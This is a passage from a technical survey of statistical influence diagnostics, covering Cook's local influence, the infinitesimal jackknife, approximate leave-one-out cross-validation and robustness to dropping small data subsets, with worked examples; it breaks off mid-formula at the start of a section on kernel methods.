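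Influence estimates are not guaranteed to rank groups well. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs for some groups. On their real data, the Newton step was generally close to the result of retraining, so most of the influence estimate's error came from ignoring how removing the group changes the curvature of the loss.

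Basu and colleagues added the second term of the series and spread the removed weight over the remaining points. For (4, 8) alone, this changes the estimate from −0.356 to −0.490; the true change is −0.571. In their experiments with logistic regression on MNIST, the second term improved the correlation with retraining by over 55 per cent when they removed half of the data. It made little difference for small random groups. The extra term depends on pairs of points, so an analyst can no longer find the most influential group by picking the points with the largest individual influence.

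Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, kept the estimates additive by calculating a separate Newton step for each point and adding the results. In logistic regression, this only requires dividing each point's influence by 1 − h. They tested the method on five data sets of images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training points. It was much more accurate than the ordinary formula on all five. The two methods gave similar results when there were many more points than parameters or when the penalty was strong.

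The correction also helps explain why influence estimates can rank groups well and still be too small. If most points have similar leverage, the ordinary formula underestimates all the effects by roughly the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. If the factors differ, the ranking can change. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the ordinary formula ranked some groups wrongly, while the rescaled estimates remained accurate.

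Rescaling works best when the removed points affect the model in different directions. For the two copies of (4, 8), rescaling gives 0.35, the sum of the changes from deleting each copy alone. The true change is more than twice as large.

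## Local influence: small changes to case weights and to the model

Cook's distance compares the fits with and without a case. In 1986 Cook argued that this comparison is too coarse for many purposes, because deletion treats a case as either exactly as reliable as the model assumes or worthless. An analyst may have a milder worry, for example that the error variance of some cases is half or double the assumed value, which is often impossible to detect from the data. Giving a case weight ω in least squares amounts to assuming that its error variance is σ²/ω. Weights between ½ and 2 therefore cover this range, while deletion, a weight of zero, corresponds to an infinite variance.

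Cook proposed starting from the full fit, making small changes to the case weights or to another part of the model, and measuring how sharply the estimates respond. He did not build on Hampel's influence curve, which he thought "may be more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnostics. An analyst who starts from the curve has to derive it, choose one of several sample versions, and decide how to summarize the change in p coefficients as one number. Frank Critchley objected in the printed discussion that Cook's method requires similar choices, since the analyst must decide what to change and how to measure the result. The two approaches are closer than Cook's remark suggests, because both use the same derivative of the estimates.

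### Likelihood displacement and normal curvature

Let L(θ) be the log-likelihood, which is minus the sum of the losses when the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a case. The perturbation vector ω collects q small changes to the model, and ω₀ stands for no change. For case weights, q = n and ω₀ is a vector of ones. Each ω gives a perturbed log-likelihood L(θ | ω), whose maximum is at θ̂_ω. The likelihood displacement is

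LD(ω) = 2[L(θ̂) − L(θ̂_ω)]

Both terms use the original likelihood, so LD measures how much worse the new estimate fits the data under the original model. Its size can be judged against a confidence region. With two parameters and a large sample, LD = 5.99 means that θ̂_ω lies on the edge of the 95 per cent region. In linear regression with known error variance, deleting a case gives LD = pD, where D is Cook's distance.

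Cook calls the graph of LD against ω the influence graph. With a single weight it is a curve, but with many weights nobody can draw it, so he describes its shape near ω₀. LD is zero at ω₀ and never negative, so its slope there is zero in every direction. The first informative quantity is the normal curvature, which along the line ω₀ + al, where a is the distance moved, equals

C = 2|lᵀΔᵀL̈⁻¹Δl|

The symbols have these meanings:

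- l is the direction of the change, a list of q numbers whose squares add up to 1, and lᵀ is the same list written as a row.
- Δ is a p × q matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of L(θ | ω) with respect to θᵢ and ωⱼ, evaluated at θ̂ and ω₀.
- L̈ is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of L(θ) at θ̂, which is −n times the Hessian of the average loss.

The matrix −L̈⁻¹Δ contains the derivatives of the estimates with respect to ω. For case weights, each column is the upweighting formula applied to one case, divided by n because the weights here start at 1 instead of 1/n. C measures how much the resulting change in the estimates affects the likelihood. For small a, LD is approximately ½Ca².

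The direction with the largest curvature, l_max, is the eigenvector of ΔᵀL̈⁻¹Δ whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. Among small changes of the same size, one in this direction raises LD the most. The large entries of l_max identify the influential weights, and their signs show which weights to raise while lowering others. The analyst can therefore find a group of cases that act together without trying every subset.

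For the four-point line, l_max is proportional to each point's x-value times its residual. Scaled to length 1, it is about (0.05, −0.40, −0.45, 0.80). The slope changes fastest if the analyst gives (4, 8) more weight and (2, 1) and (3, 3) less. The curvature in this direction, C_max, is 2.55, with the mean squared residual as the estimate of σ².

Cook suggested 2 as a reference value, and his formula for a single regression coefficient shows where it comes from:

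C_max = 2 · mean(r²e²) / [mean(r²) · mean(e²)]

Here e is a case's residual from the fit, and r is what remains of the predictor after regressing it on the other predictors. For a sample mean, r is 1 for every observation, so C_max is always 2. In a regression, C_max exceeds 2 when cases with large residuals also tend to have extreme predictor values.

A curvature of 2 does not rule out a gross error. The sample 0, 1, 2, 1,000 also has C_max = 2, because the outlier inflates the variance estimate that scales the curvature. But the outlier's entry in l_max is 0.87, while the other entries are each about −0.29. Cook therefore recommended inspecting l_max even when C_max is small.

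### Two cases with the same deletion effect

When the analyst changes only one case's weight, the curvature is

C = 2e²h/σ² = 2(1 − h)²pD

where h is the leverage. Cook compared two cases with pD = 3.5, so that deleting either one has the same effect. Case A has leverage 0.95 and a curvature of about 0.02. Case B has leverage 0.01 and a curvature of about 6.9. Critchley pointed out that the leverage and the deletion effect determine the whole influence graph for a single weight, which gives the following values.

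| Weight of the case | LD for case A | LD for case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 2.83 |
| 0.01 | 2.42 | 3.43 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The fit hardly changes if the error variance of case A is ten times the assumed value, because even with a tenth of its weight, case A has a leverage of 0.66 and the fit stays close to its observed value. The assumed variance matters only if it is so wrong that case A carries almost no information. For case B, an error variance only twice the assumed value is enough to matter.

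The contrast is real, but the example is extreme. For B to have pD = 3.5 with so little leverage, its residual must be about 18.5 times the error's standard deviation, which would be obvious in any residual plot. A's residual is about a tenth of a standard deviation.

When every leverage is small, C is close to 2pD, so ranking single cases by curvature gives almost the same order as ranking them by deletion. This fits the result in *A diagnostic procedure based on local influence* (2004) that a local influence measure and Cook's distance are asymptotically equivalent. For single cases, the local approach adds most to deletion when some leverages are high.

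### Snow geese and rats

Cook's first data set came from a test of methods for counting snow geese. For each of 45 flocks, an observer estimated the number of birds by eye, and an aerial photograph supplied the true count. Cook regressed the true count on the estimate and found C_max = 14.37, about seven times the reference value.

The points spread out more widely as the flocks get larger. The direction l_max raised the weights of flocks with large positive residuals and lowered the weights of flocks with large negative ones, or the reverse. This pattern suggests that the error variances are unequal, so the natural remedy is to model the variances instead of deleting a flock. R. W. Farebrother noted in the discussion that a closely related curvature resembles a standard test statistic for unequal variances.

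The second data set has 19 rats. The response is the percentage of a dose found in the liver, and the predictors are body weight, liver weight and relative dose. Rat 3 had already stood out in the deletion analysis, with D = 0.93 and a leverage of 0.85. G. J. S. Ross explained the leverage by noting that for every other rat the relative dose was body weight divided by 200. Rat 3 therefore provides almost all the information that separates the effects of dose and body weight.

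When the case weights are changed, C_max is only 3.58. The formula for a single weight gives a curvature of about 0.2 for rat 3, so this rat resembles case A. The entries of l_max suggested that the error variance depends on liver weight, and a separate test supported this, but Cook warned that the pattern could be misleading because l_max results from a search over many directions.

Cook then changed the predictors instead of the case weights. The analyst has to choose a scale for the possible error in each predictor. He used 1 gram for body weight and tried four scales for relative dose.

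| Scale of the error in relative dose | C_max |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.8 |
| 0.02 | 9.4 |
| 0.03 | 20.5 |
| 0.04 | 36.0 |

The largest entry of l_max always belonged to the dose of rat 3. At a scale of 0.03, changing that dose by 0.015 and the other predictor values by less, relative to each predictor's scale, moved the estimates outside their 95 per cent confidence region.

Changing the weights and changing the predictors can single out different cases because the two affect a coefficient differently. For one coefficient θ̂, l_max is proportional to re when the weights change and to e − θ̂r when that coefficient's predictor changes. For the line through the origin, r is x.

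| Point | Entry of l_max, case weights | Entry of l_max, x-values |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| (2, 1) | −0.40 | −0.57 |
| (3, 3) | −0.45 | −0.68 |
| (4, 8) | 0.80 | −0.45 |

The slope changes most when the weight of (4, 8) is perturbed, but among the x-values it is most sensitive to that of (3, 3). An error of 0.1 in that x-value changes the slope by about 0.02.

The coefficients can change a lot even when the curvature is small. In Longley's employment data, rounding errors in the last digit of the predictors leave only about one significant digit of the coefficients stable. Yet the maximum curvature, C_max, for such errors is only 0.18, because the likelihood is so flat that very different coefficients fit almost equally well.

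### The choice of perturbation

In the rat data, doubling the scale of the dose error from 0.02 to 0.04 nearly quadruples C_max. R. M. Loynes, who opened the printed discussion, showed that the same problem arises with case weights. If the analyst writes each weight as (1 + ω)/2 instead of ω, every curvature falls to a quarter, although the model and data are the same. He asked why 2 should then be the right reference value.

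Cook replied that applying the same smooth transformation to every component leaves l_max unchanged and multiplies every curvature by a known factor. The analyst can multiply the reference value by the same factor, which gives ½ in Loynes's example. Cook based the reference value of 2 on experience with case weights in linear models and did not claim that it applied elsewhere. For predictors, he suggested working out how large an error would produce a worrying curvature and comparing that error with what is known about the measurements.

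This reply does not cover transformations that treat the components differently, which can also change l_max. It also does not settle what to change. R. Beckman worried that an analyst could try one scheme after another until something looked influential, and asked whether every data set would show some local influence. He also found it unclear what to do about an influential case once deletion was no longer the obvious remedy. Cook agreed that analysts should develop new schemes carefully and use them reluctantly.

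Anthony Atkinson raised the problem of masking, using a simulated data set of 30 good cases and 20 bad ones. Cook generated similar data and found that when there were up to five or six bad cases, the largest entries of l_max always belonged to them. With a larger share of bad cases, l_max alone became unreliable. Shi and Huang (2011), in *Stepwise local influence analysis*, later proposed repeating the analysis until no further influential cases appear, and reported that this can uncover masked cases.

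Poon and Poon (1999), in *Conformal normal curvature and assessment of local influence*, put curvature on a common scale. For the likelihood displacement, their conformal normal curvature divides C by the square root of the sum of the squared curvatures in all the eigenvector directions. The result lies between 0 and 1 and does not change if the analyst rescales all the perturbations by the same factor. However, it no longer measures the size of the effect. For example, in any model with a single coefficient, it equals 1 in the direction l_max, however stable the estimate.

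For the four points, the conformal curvatures of the individual weights are 0.00, 0.16, 0.20 and 0.64. Poon and Poon's benchmark is twice the average, here 0.5, which only (4, 8) exceeds. *Spatial Censored Regression Models in R* (2021) also describes an alternative by Zhu and Lee, the mean plus two standard deviations, which no case can exceed in a sample of five or fewer. The same work says there is no general rule for judging how influential a case is.

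Another difficulty arises when the analyst replaces LD, which has zero slope at ω₀, with a quantity that has a nonzero slope there, such as a coefficient or a test statistic. Fung and Kwan (1997) showed in *A Note on Local Influence Based on Normal Curvature* that the nonzero slope makes the normal curvature depend on the quantity's units, which can make the conclusions ambiguous. The conformal version has the same defect.

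Zhu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2007), in *Perturbation selection and influence measures in local influence analysis*, tackled the choice of perturbation directly. They keep θ fixed and calculate the Fisher information matrix G for ω, which measures how quickly the distribution of the data changes with each component of ω. A diagonal entry gives the amount of change that one component introduces, and an off-diagonal entry shows how far two components overlap. In a suitable scheme, G at ω₀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so all the components introduce the same amount of change and none overlap. If G is positive definite but does not have this form, the analyst can transform the perturbations with

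ω̃ = ω₀ + c^(−1/2) G^(1/2)(ω − ω₀)

where c is any positive constant.

Case weights in normal regression meet this condition, since the diagonal entries are all ½ and the off-diagonal entries are zero. Weights on whole clusters generally do not, because changing a cluster's weight changes the model more when the cluster has more observations. Without a correction, large families or patients with many visits tend to look influential only because they contribute more observations.

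Zhu and colleagues also divide the first- and second-order effects of a change by the amount of change, calculated using G, so their measures do not depend on how the analyst parameterizes a scheme. In Loynes's example, the curvature and the amount of change both fall to a quarter, so their ratio stays the same.

By this standard, Cook's scheme for the rats has redundant components. With the coefficients fixed, changing a rat's body weight and changing its dose both only shift its expected response, so G has no inverse. The two changes still affect the refitted coefficients differently, so the redundancy doesn't invalidate his finding about rat 3. G can make the components of a scheme comparable, but the analyst still has to decide whether to focus on errors in the weights or in the predictors.

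### Generalized linear and mixed models

Cook could apply the curvature formula beyond linear regression because it requires only a smooth likelihood. Generalized linear models extend regression to responses such as counts, yes-or-no outcomes and survival times. In logistic regression, the formula for case weights has the same form as in least squares, with suitably scaled residuals and predictors. In data on the survival times of 17 leukaemia patients, Cook changed the logarithm of the white blood cell count, and l_max identified the same patient as deletion had. In 1990, William Thomas and Cook extended the approach to predictions from generalized linear models.

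Mixed models add random effects, for example a separate level for each patient with repeated measurements. Beckman, Christopher Nachtsheim and Cook applied local influence to them in 1987. Emmanuel Lesaffre and Geert Verbeke later suggested examining any case whose curvature is more than twice the average. *A new regression model for positive data* (2018) uses this rule for a different kind of regression.

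If some data are missing, the likelihood can be hard to compute. Zhu and Lee replaced it with the function that the EM algorithm, a standard method for incomplete data, maximizes at each step. Shi, Zhu and Ibrahim (2009), in *Local Influence for Generalized Linear Models with Missing Covariates*, used small changes to test assumptions about why predictor values are missing, which deleting cases cannot do. *Inference and local influence diagnostics for unit-Lindley additive partially linear models* (2026) applies local influence to a regression with smooth curves, using a penalized likelihood in place of the ordinary one.

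## The infinitesimal jackknife and approximate cross-validation

If an estimate changes a lot when we delete observations one at a time, it would probably also change a lot from one sample to another. The jackknife uses this to estimate a variance, and cross-validation uses the same deletions to estimate how well a model predicts new data. Both require a refit for every observation, and influence functions can avoid these refits.

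### From deletion to a derivative

Let θ̂₍₋ᵢ₎ be the estimate without observation i, and let θ̄ be the average of these n estimates. The ordinary jackknife estimates the variance of θ̂ by

(n − 1)/n · Σ (θ̂₍₋ᵢ₎ − θ̄)²

and its bias by (n − 1)(θ̄ − θ̂). Any two of the n estimates share all but two of their observations, so they differ far less than estimates from independent samples would. The factor in front of the sum makes up for this. For a sample mean, the result is exactly the textbook variance, the sum of squared deviations divided by n(n − 1).

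Jaeckel lowered each weight by a small amount ε instead of the full 1/n. If Dᵢ is the derivative of the estimate with respect to the weight of observation i, the estimate becomes approximately θ̂ − εDᵢ. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant leaves the estimate unchanged, so the Dᵢ add up to zero and the average of the n perturbed estimates stays at θ̂. He then defined a variance estimate for every ε:

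V(ε) = (1 − ε)/(n²ε²) · Σ (perturbed estimate i − their average)²

At ε = 1/n this is the ordinary jackknife. As ε goes to zero, each squared deviation is approximately ε²Dᵢ², the ε² cancels, and what remains is the infinitesimal jackknife:

V = Σ Dᵢ² / n²

The Dᵢ are the values of the influence curve at the observations, computed from the sample rather than the population. The formula is therefore the sample version of Hampel's asymptotic variance, the mean of IC² divided by n.

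For the four-point line, the Dᵢ are 0.07, −0.53, −0.60 and 1.07, which gives a variance of 0.112 and a standard error of 0.33. The ordinary jackknife gives a variance of 0.288 and a standard error of 0.54. Most of the gap comes from (4, 8), because deleting it changes the slope by more than twice what the derivative predicts.

If the errors are independent and have equal variances, then for these x-values the infinitesimal jackknife is on average 39 per cent too low and the ordinary jackknife is 29 per cent too high. The infinitesimal jackknife uses the raw residuals, which are too small at points with high leverage. The ordinary jackknife divides each residual by 1 − h, which overcorrects.

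The gap between the two estimates closes as the sample grows. Jaeckel proved that both converge to the asymptotic variance if the population has finitely many possible values and the derivatives are continuous near the population weights. He also gave conditions for general populations. In *Asymptotic Equivalence of the Jackknife and Infinitesimal Jackknife Variance Estimators*, Gottlieb (2003) proved the equivalence for smooth functions of the mean and for certain weighted averages of the ordered observations that leave out the extremes. Jaeckel thought the choice in large samples would probably depend on which version is easier to compute.

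The infinitesimal jackknife requires a smooth statistic. For the sample −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, the empirical influence curve of the median is zero everywhere, so the infinitesimal jackknife estimates the median's variance as zero. The ordinary jackknife gives 0.8, but it is also unreliable for medians.

Jaeckel also estimated the covariance of two statistics by replacing Dᵢ² with the product of their derivatives, and he used second derivatives to estimate the bias of a single statistic. He tried the bias estimate on the sample variance with divisor n, which averages (n − 1)/n times the true variance. The correction removed the bias of order 1/n but left a bias of order 1/n². To remove the bias completely, he had to change an n to n − 1 in the formula, and he admitted that he had chosen such constants "somewhat arbitrarily".

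### The sandwich estimator

For an M-estimator, the upweighting formula gives Dᵢ = −H⁻¹gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the observation's own loss. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

V = H⁻¹GH⁻¹ / n

where G is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ. Statisticians call this the sandwich estimator, because G lies between two copies of H⁻¹. With one parameter, it is the mean squared score divided by n times the square of the score's mean slope, which is the form in Jaeckel's memorandum.

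If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model is correct, G and H are nearly equal in large samples. The sandwich formula then reduces to H⁻¹/n, the usual variance of a maximum likelihood estimate. If the model is wrong, G and H can differ, and H⁻¹/n can be far from the true variance, while the sandwich formula still approximates it.

Jaeckel showed the advantage with the slope of a regression line. If the predictor t is shifted and scaled so that its values sum to zero and their squares sum to 1, the classical variance estimate is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − 2, which assumes that all the errors have the same variance. The infinitesimal jackknife gives Σt²r² instead, where r is the residual. If errors are larger at values of t far from zero, this sum gives them more weight, as it should, because errors there affect the slope more.

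The method uses only one residual to estimate each error's variance, so it relies on averaging over many observations. Jaeckel therefore required that no small group of observations contribute too large a share of Σt². The four-point data would fail this requirement, since (4, 8) alone contributes more than half of the sum of the squared x-values.

An intermediate method still deletes observations but avoids full refits. Shao's *One-Step Jackknife for M-Estimators Computed Using Newton's Method* covers estimates computed by repeated Newton steps. The ordinary jackknife repeats the whole computation n times. Shao's one-step versions need no iteration, and he proved them asymptotically equivalent to one another.

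### Bagging and random forests

A decision tree predicts by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the predictors. A small change in an observation's weight either leaves the questions unchanged or abruptly changes one of them, so the derivative is as useless here as it is for the median. Bagging smooths out these jumps. It draws many bootstrap samples, each of n observations chosen at random with replacement, fits a tree to each and averages the predictions. Random forests also choose the predictor for each question from a random subset of the predictors.

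Bradley Efron applied the infinitesimal jackknife to the average. Suppose observation i becomes slightly more likely to enter a bootstrap sample. Samples with several copies of it then become more common, and the averaged prediction shifts towards the predictions from those samples. Working out the rate of this shift gives

V = Σ [covariance of Nᵢ and t]²

where Nᵢ is the number of times that observation i appears in a bootstrap sample and t is the prediction of the tree fitted to that sample. The calculation uses trees that the analyst has already grown and never differentiates a tree.

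For a bagged sample mean, the formula estimates the variance as Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/n². *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021) shows that this estimate is on average (n − 1)/n times the true variance, which makes it 5 per cent too small for 20 observations.

A larger error comes from using a limited number of bootstrap samples, because noise in each of the n covariances adds to the total. In *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013) found that the direct formula needs a number of samples proportional to n^1.5, and proposed a correction that makes it proportional to n. With 100 times as much data, the corrected formula needs 100 times as many trees instead of 1,000 times as many. For the same accuracy, the ordinary jackknife needs 1.7 times as many bootstrap samples as the infinitesimal jackknife. *Asymptotic Theory for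 Random Forests* (2014) later proved that the infinitesimal jackknife can estimate the variance of a forest's predictions, and used it to compute 95 per cent confidence intervals for predicted house prices.

### Cross-validation without n refits

A model's loss on its training data is too optimistic an estimate of its loss on new data, because the model was fitted to the training data. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model without each point in turn, measures the loss on that point and averages the n losses. Analysts also use it to choose the strength λ of a penalty, by repeating the procedure for each candidate value. With 10,000 points and 50 values of λ, this requires 500,000 fits.

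Two formulas estimate the parameters without point i from a single fit. In both, gᵢ is the gradient of that point's loss at θ̂.

Infinitesimal jackknife: θ̂ + H⁻¹gᵢ/n

Newton step: θ̂ + H₍₋ᵢ₎⁻¹gᵢ/n

H₍₋ᵢ₎ is the Hessian after removing point i's contribution, still divided by n. Inverting a Hessian takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. The infinitesimal jackknife does this once and then needs only a matrix–vector multiplication per point, while the Newton step needs n inversions if each inverse is computed separately. Wilson, Kasy and Mackey (2020) point out in *Approximate Cross-validation* that, for many losses, each point changes the Hessian by a matrix of rank one, so an update formula can give all n inverses in about the time of one.

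In least squares, the error at a left-out point is r/(1 − h), where r is the point's residual in the full fit and h is its leverage. The Newton step reproduces this error exactly, while the infinitesimal jackknife gives r(1 + h), the first two terms of the series r(1 + h + h² + …). The jackknife therefore underestimates the cross-validation loss in unpenalized least squares, unless every point has zero residual or zero leverage.

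| Estimate for the four-point line | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Training loss | 1.31 |
| Infinitesimal jackknife | 2.33 |
| Newton step | 3.57 |
| Exact leave-one-out | 3.57 |

### Error bounds and their conditions

For least squares with moderate leverages, the cross-validation estimate of the loss exceeds the training loss by order p/n, where p is the number of parameters. An approximation to cross-validation is useful only if its error is much smaller than this difference.

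Wilson and colleagues review two earlier results for the Newton step. For a fixed λ, Beirami and others showed in 2017 that the approximate and exact parameters differ by an amount of order 1/n². They assumed that the parameters lie in a bounded region and that the estimates converge to a point inside it. Kamiar Rahnama Rad and Arian Maleki showed that, for a fixed number of parameters, the error in the cross-validation loss shrinks faster than 1/n. Their result applies to models whose predictions depend on a linear combination of the predictors, with independent data from one distribution. Neither result shows how the error depends on λ, which matters when an analyst compares many values of λ.

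Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, studied the infinitesimal version for any set of changes to the weights, including leaving out k points at a time and drawing bootstrap samples. Their assumptions are that

- each gradient is continuously differentiable in the parameters
- the Hessian has an inverse of limited size throughout the parameter region
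- the averages of the squared gradients and squared second derivatives are bounded
- the second derivatives change at a limited rate near θ̂.

The error bound also requires a limit δ on how far the reweighting shifts the average gradient and the average Hessian at any parameters in the region. If δ is small enough, the error is at most δ² times a constant that an analyst can calculate from the data.

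For leaving out a fixed number of points, δ is proportional to the largest gradient or second derivative divided by n. If both stay bounded as n grows, the error is of order 1/n². Earlier work generally assumed bounded gradients, which excludes even estimating the mean of normal data, because the largest gradient grows with the sample size. Giordano and colleagues require only bounded averages and still guarantee an error of order 1/n.

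These results concern model assessment, which means estimating one model's performance. In *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees* (2019), William Stephenson and Tamara Broderick noted that they knew of no theory covering the choice between models, and their experiments on that choice showed complicated behaviour.

Wilson and colleagues supplied such a theory. They assume that every leave-one-out loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount, that certain averages of the gradients and curvatures are bounded, and that the Hessian changes at a limited rate. Under these assumptions, both approximations give a cross-validation loss that differs from the exact one by at most a constant divided by n², with the same constant for every λ.

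Exact and approximate cross-validation can choose very different values of λ even when their losses are close. Even in ridge regression, where the penalty is the sum of squared coefficients, the cross-validation loss can have several minima as λ varies, and the approximation may pick a different one. Wilson and colleagues proved that the parameters chosen by the two procedures are still within order 1/n of each other if the Hessian is also bounded and the unpenalized fit does not already minimize the penalty. This difference is usually negligible compared with the sampling error, which is of order 1/√n.

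The guarantees fail for the lasso because its penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, has a kink at zero, where the Hessian does not exist. Several researchers had applied the formulas only to the coefficients that were nonzero in the full fit. Their method works when the same coefficients are nonzero in every leave-one-out fit, but it can fail when removing a point makes a zero coefficient nonzero or a nonzero one zero. Wilson and colleagues constructed a one-parameter example in which the infinitesimal jackknife's error is of order 1/n, the same order as the correction it is meant to estimate.

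Their remedy approximates only the loss by a quadratic and keeps the penalty exact. They compared the methods on a logistic regression with 150 data points, 151 parameters and a lasso penalty. At small values of λ, the infinitesimal jackknife led to a badly wrong choice of λ, and the relative error of the Newton step exceeded 100 per cent. The new method stayed much closer to exact cross-validation.

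On three biological data sets, the approximation was 14 to 27 times faster than exact cross-validation, with relative errors below 0.02. Halving the penalty on one of these data sets raised the speed-up to 97 times but also raised the error to 0.137, because the loss then had less curvature.

Adding more terms of the Taylor series can reduce the error further. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019) gives an algorithm for this and bounds the error in terms of quantities that an analyst can compute, but leaves numerical experiments to future work.

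### As many parameters as data points

Bounds of order 1/n² can be misleading when the number of parameters, p, grows with the sample size, n. The average leverage in an unpenalized regression is p/n, so if p = n/2, the average leverage is ½ however large the sample is. Removing one point then still changes the curvature substantially in that point's direction.

The table lists cross-validation losses for least squares, as multiples of the training loss, when all the points have the same leverage.

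| Parameters per data point | Infinitesimal jackknife | Newton step and exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3.61 | 100 |

The infinitesimal jackknife estimate here is at most 4 times the training loss, while the true multiple has no upper limit. The estimate would therefore make a model that fits its training data almost perfectly look far better than it is. A penalty reduces this problem by lowering the leverages.

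The rescaled influence functions of Rubinstein and Hopkins correct this by dividing each point's influence by 1 − h. In logistic regression, h is q(1 − q)xᵀH⁻¹x, where q is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label and H is the Hessian of the summed loss.

Their theorem bounds the difference between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step for the whole group. It requires that no point supply nearly all the curvature in any direction, and that different points affect the model in nearly unrelated directions. Two copies of the point (4, 8) violate the second condition because they affect the model in the same direction.

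For least squares with p normally distributed predictors and p a fixed fraction of n, a rough calculation by Rubinstein and Hopkins suggests that the rescaled estimate is close to the Newton step when the group is much smaller than n/√p. With 10,000 points and 5,000 parameters, n/√p is about 140. The earlier bound by Giordano and colleagues applies only to groups smaller than about n/p², which here is less than one point. This doesn't prove that the ordinary formula fails, but in the experiments it often does.

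In one experiment, Rubinstein and Hopkins took smaller and smaller samples from 40,000 film reviews with 512 features each. The ordinary formula became less accurate as the sample shrank, while the rescaled one stayed much more accurate. In another, they added a wrongly labelled picture of a car to the training data and estimated the effect of removing it. The ordinary formula tended to underestimate that effect, so someone using it to search for harmful data could overlook such a picture. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect rescaling to be a secure general defence against deliberate tampering.

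In work accepted for a 2026 conference, Rubinstein and Hopkins studied the error of the Newton step. Many earlier bounds assume that the curvature stays above a positive minimum at all parameter values. Logistic regression does not meet this assumption, because its curvature falls towards zero as the parameters grow. A penalty of strength λ adds curvature, but the bounds then contain 1/λ³. With the small penalties that give the best predictions, they can grow with the sample size instead of shrinking. Other bounds assume curvature in a region that contains the retrained parameters, but the analyst does not know where those are before retraining.

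Their new theorem assumes upward curvature only near the endpoint of the Newton step, a point the analyst can compute, and assumes that the Hessian changes slowly along the step. If the curvature is large enough relative to that change, the loss on the remaining data has a minimum near the endpoint. For a convex loss, this minimum is the retrained model.

They then derived rates for logistic regression with normally distributed predictors, where the number of parameters p and the number of removed points k are both much smaller than √n. For a random group, the Newton step's error is of order kp/n², up to logarithmic factors. The ordinary influence estimate differs from the Newton step by

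(k^1.5 p^0.5 + k^0.5 p^1.5) / n²

If k is smaller than p, this is larger than the Newton step's error by a factor of about √(p/k). For one point and 400 parameters, the factor is about 20, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the worst possible group rather than a random one, the Newton step's advantage disappears once k reaches p, because both quantities are then of order k²/n².

The calculation also showed that the rescaled estimate corrects for each removed point separately and so misses their joint effect on the total curvature. Removing k random points multiplies that curvature by about (n − k)/n, so multiplying the rescaled estimate by n/(n − k) fixes the problem. In experiments on artificial data and film reviews, this doubly rescaled estimate was much more accurate than the singly rescaled one, especially for large k.

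### Small sets that reverse a conclusion

Because influence estimates are additive, an analyst can find the group of a given size with the largest predicted effect without trying every combination of observations. That group consists of the observations with the largest individual effects in the chosen direction.

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager used this to test conclusions in economics. The analyst chooses a change that would matter, such as a coefficient changing sign or losing its statistical significance, then calculates each observation's influence on the relevant quantity. The analyst sorts the influences and adds them up, starting with the largest, until the total predicts the change. The measure of robustness is the share of the data needed to reach that total.

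They found that removing less than 1 per cent of the sample could reverse some results from prominent studies, even when the standard errors were small. This matters to economists because surveys always miss some people, others refuse to answer, and policy makers want to apply the results to other populations. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same search to studies of gene activity in single cells.

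Refitting once without the selected observations shows whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the analyst has found a small set that reverses it, however crude the approximation was. But the search can also miss such a set. Suppose a conclusion depends on the slope of the four-point line being above 1. The influence estimates predict that removing (4, 8) lowers the slope by 0.27 and removing (1, 2) lowers it by another 0.02, while the other removals raise it. By these estimates, no set of removals can bring the slope below 1.2, but removing (4, 8) alone actually lowers it to 0.93.

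Reversing a result by removing a small set of observations also does not prove that anything is wrong with the data. Suppose the influences Dᵢ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, so that the estimate has a standard error of s/√n. Removing the most influential 1 per cent on one side moves the estimate by about 0.027s, whatever the sample size. That is 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 observations and 27 with a million. A real effect that is small compared with the variation between observations can therefore be highly significant and still depend on 1 per cent of the observations, even if they are all valid. A standard error describes the variation between random samples, and random sampling does not leave out all the most influential observations on one side together. The reversal matters if the people missing from the sample, or those in the population to which the result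 is applied next, might differ from the sample in the same way that the reduced sample does.

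## Influence in support vector machines and kernel methods

The formulas so far apply to models with a fixed number of parameters. A kernel method instead fits a function, often from a space with infinitely many dimensions. Hampel's derivative still exists for many of these methods, and we can use it to identify the ones that are easily distorted by a few bad observations.

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart. The linear kernel is the inner product xᵀx′. Write Φ(x) for the function k(·, x), which gives the similarity of every input to x. Weighted sums of these functions, together with their limits, make up the kernel's function space. The inner product of f and Φ(x) in this space is f(x), so a prediction is linear in f, just as θᵀx is linear in θ. Regularized risk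 minimization chooses the function f that minimizes

mean of L(y, f(x)) + λ‖f‖²

where λ is positive and ‖f‖ is the length of f in the function space. With squared loss this gives the least-squares support vector machine. The standard support vector machine (SVM) for labels y = ±1 uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf(x)), which is zero for points on the correct side with a margin yf(x) of at least 1.

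### An operator in place of the Hessian

Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, gave conditions for the influence curves of kernel classifiers to exist. They treated regression in a second article, Christmann and Steinwart (2007), *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*. Let L′ and L″ be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the prediction. The influence curve at z = (x, y) is then

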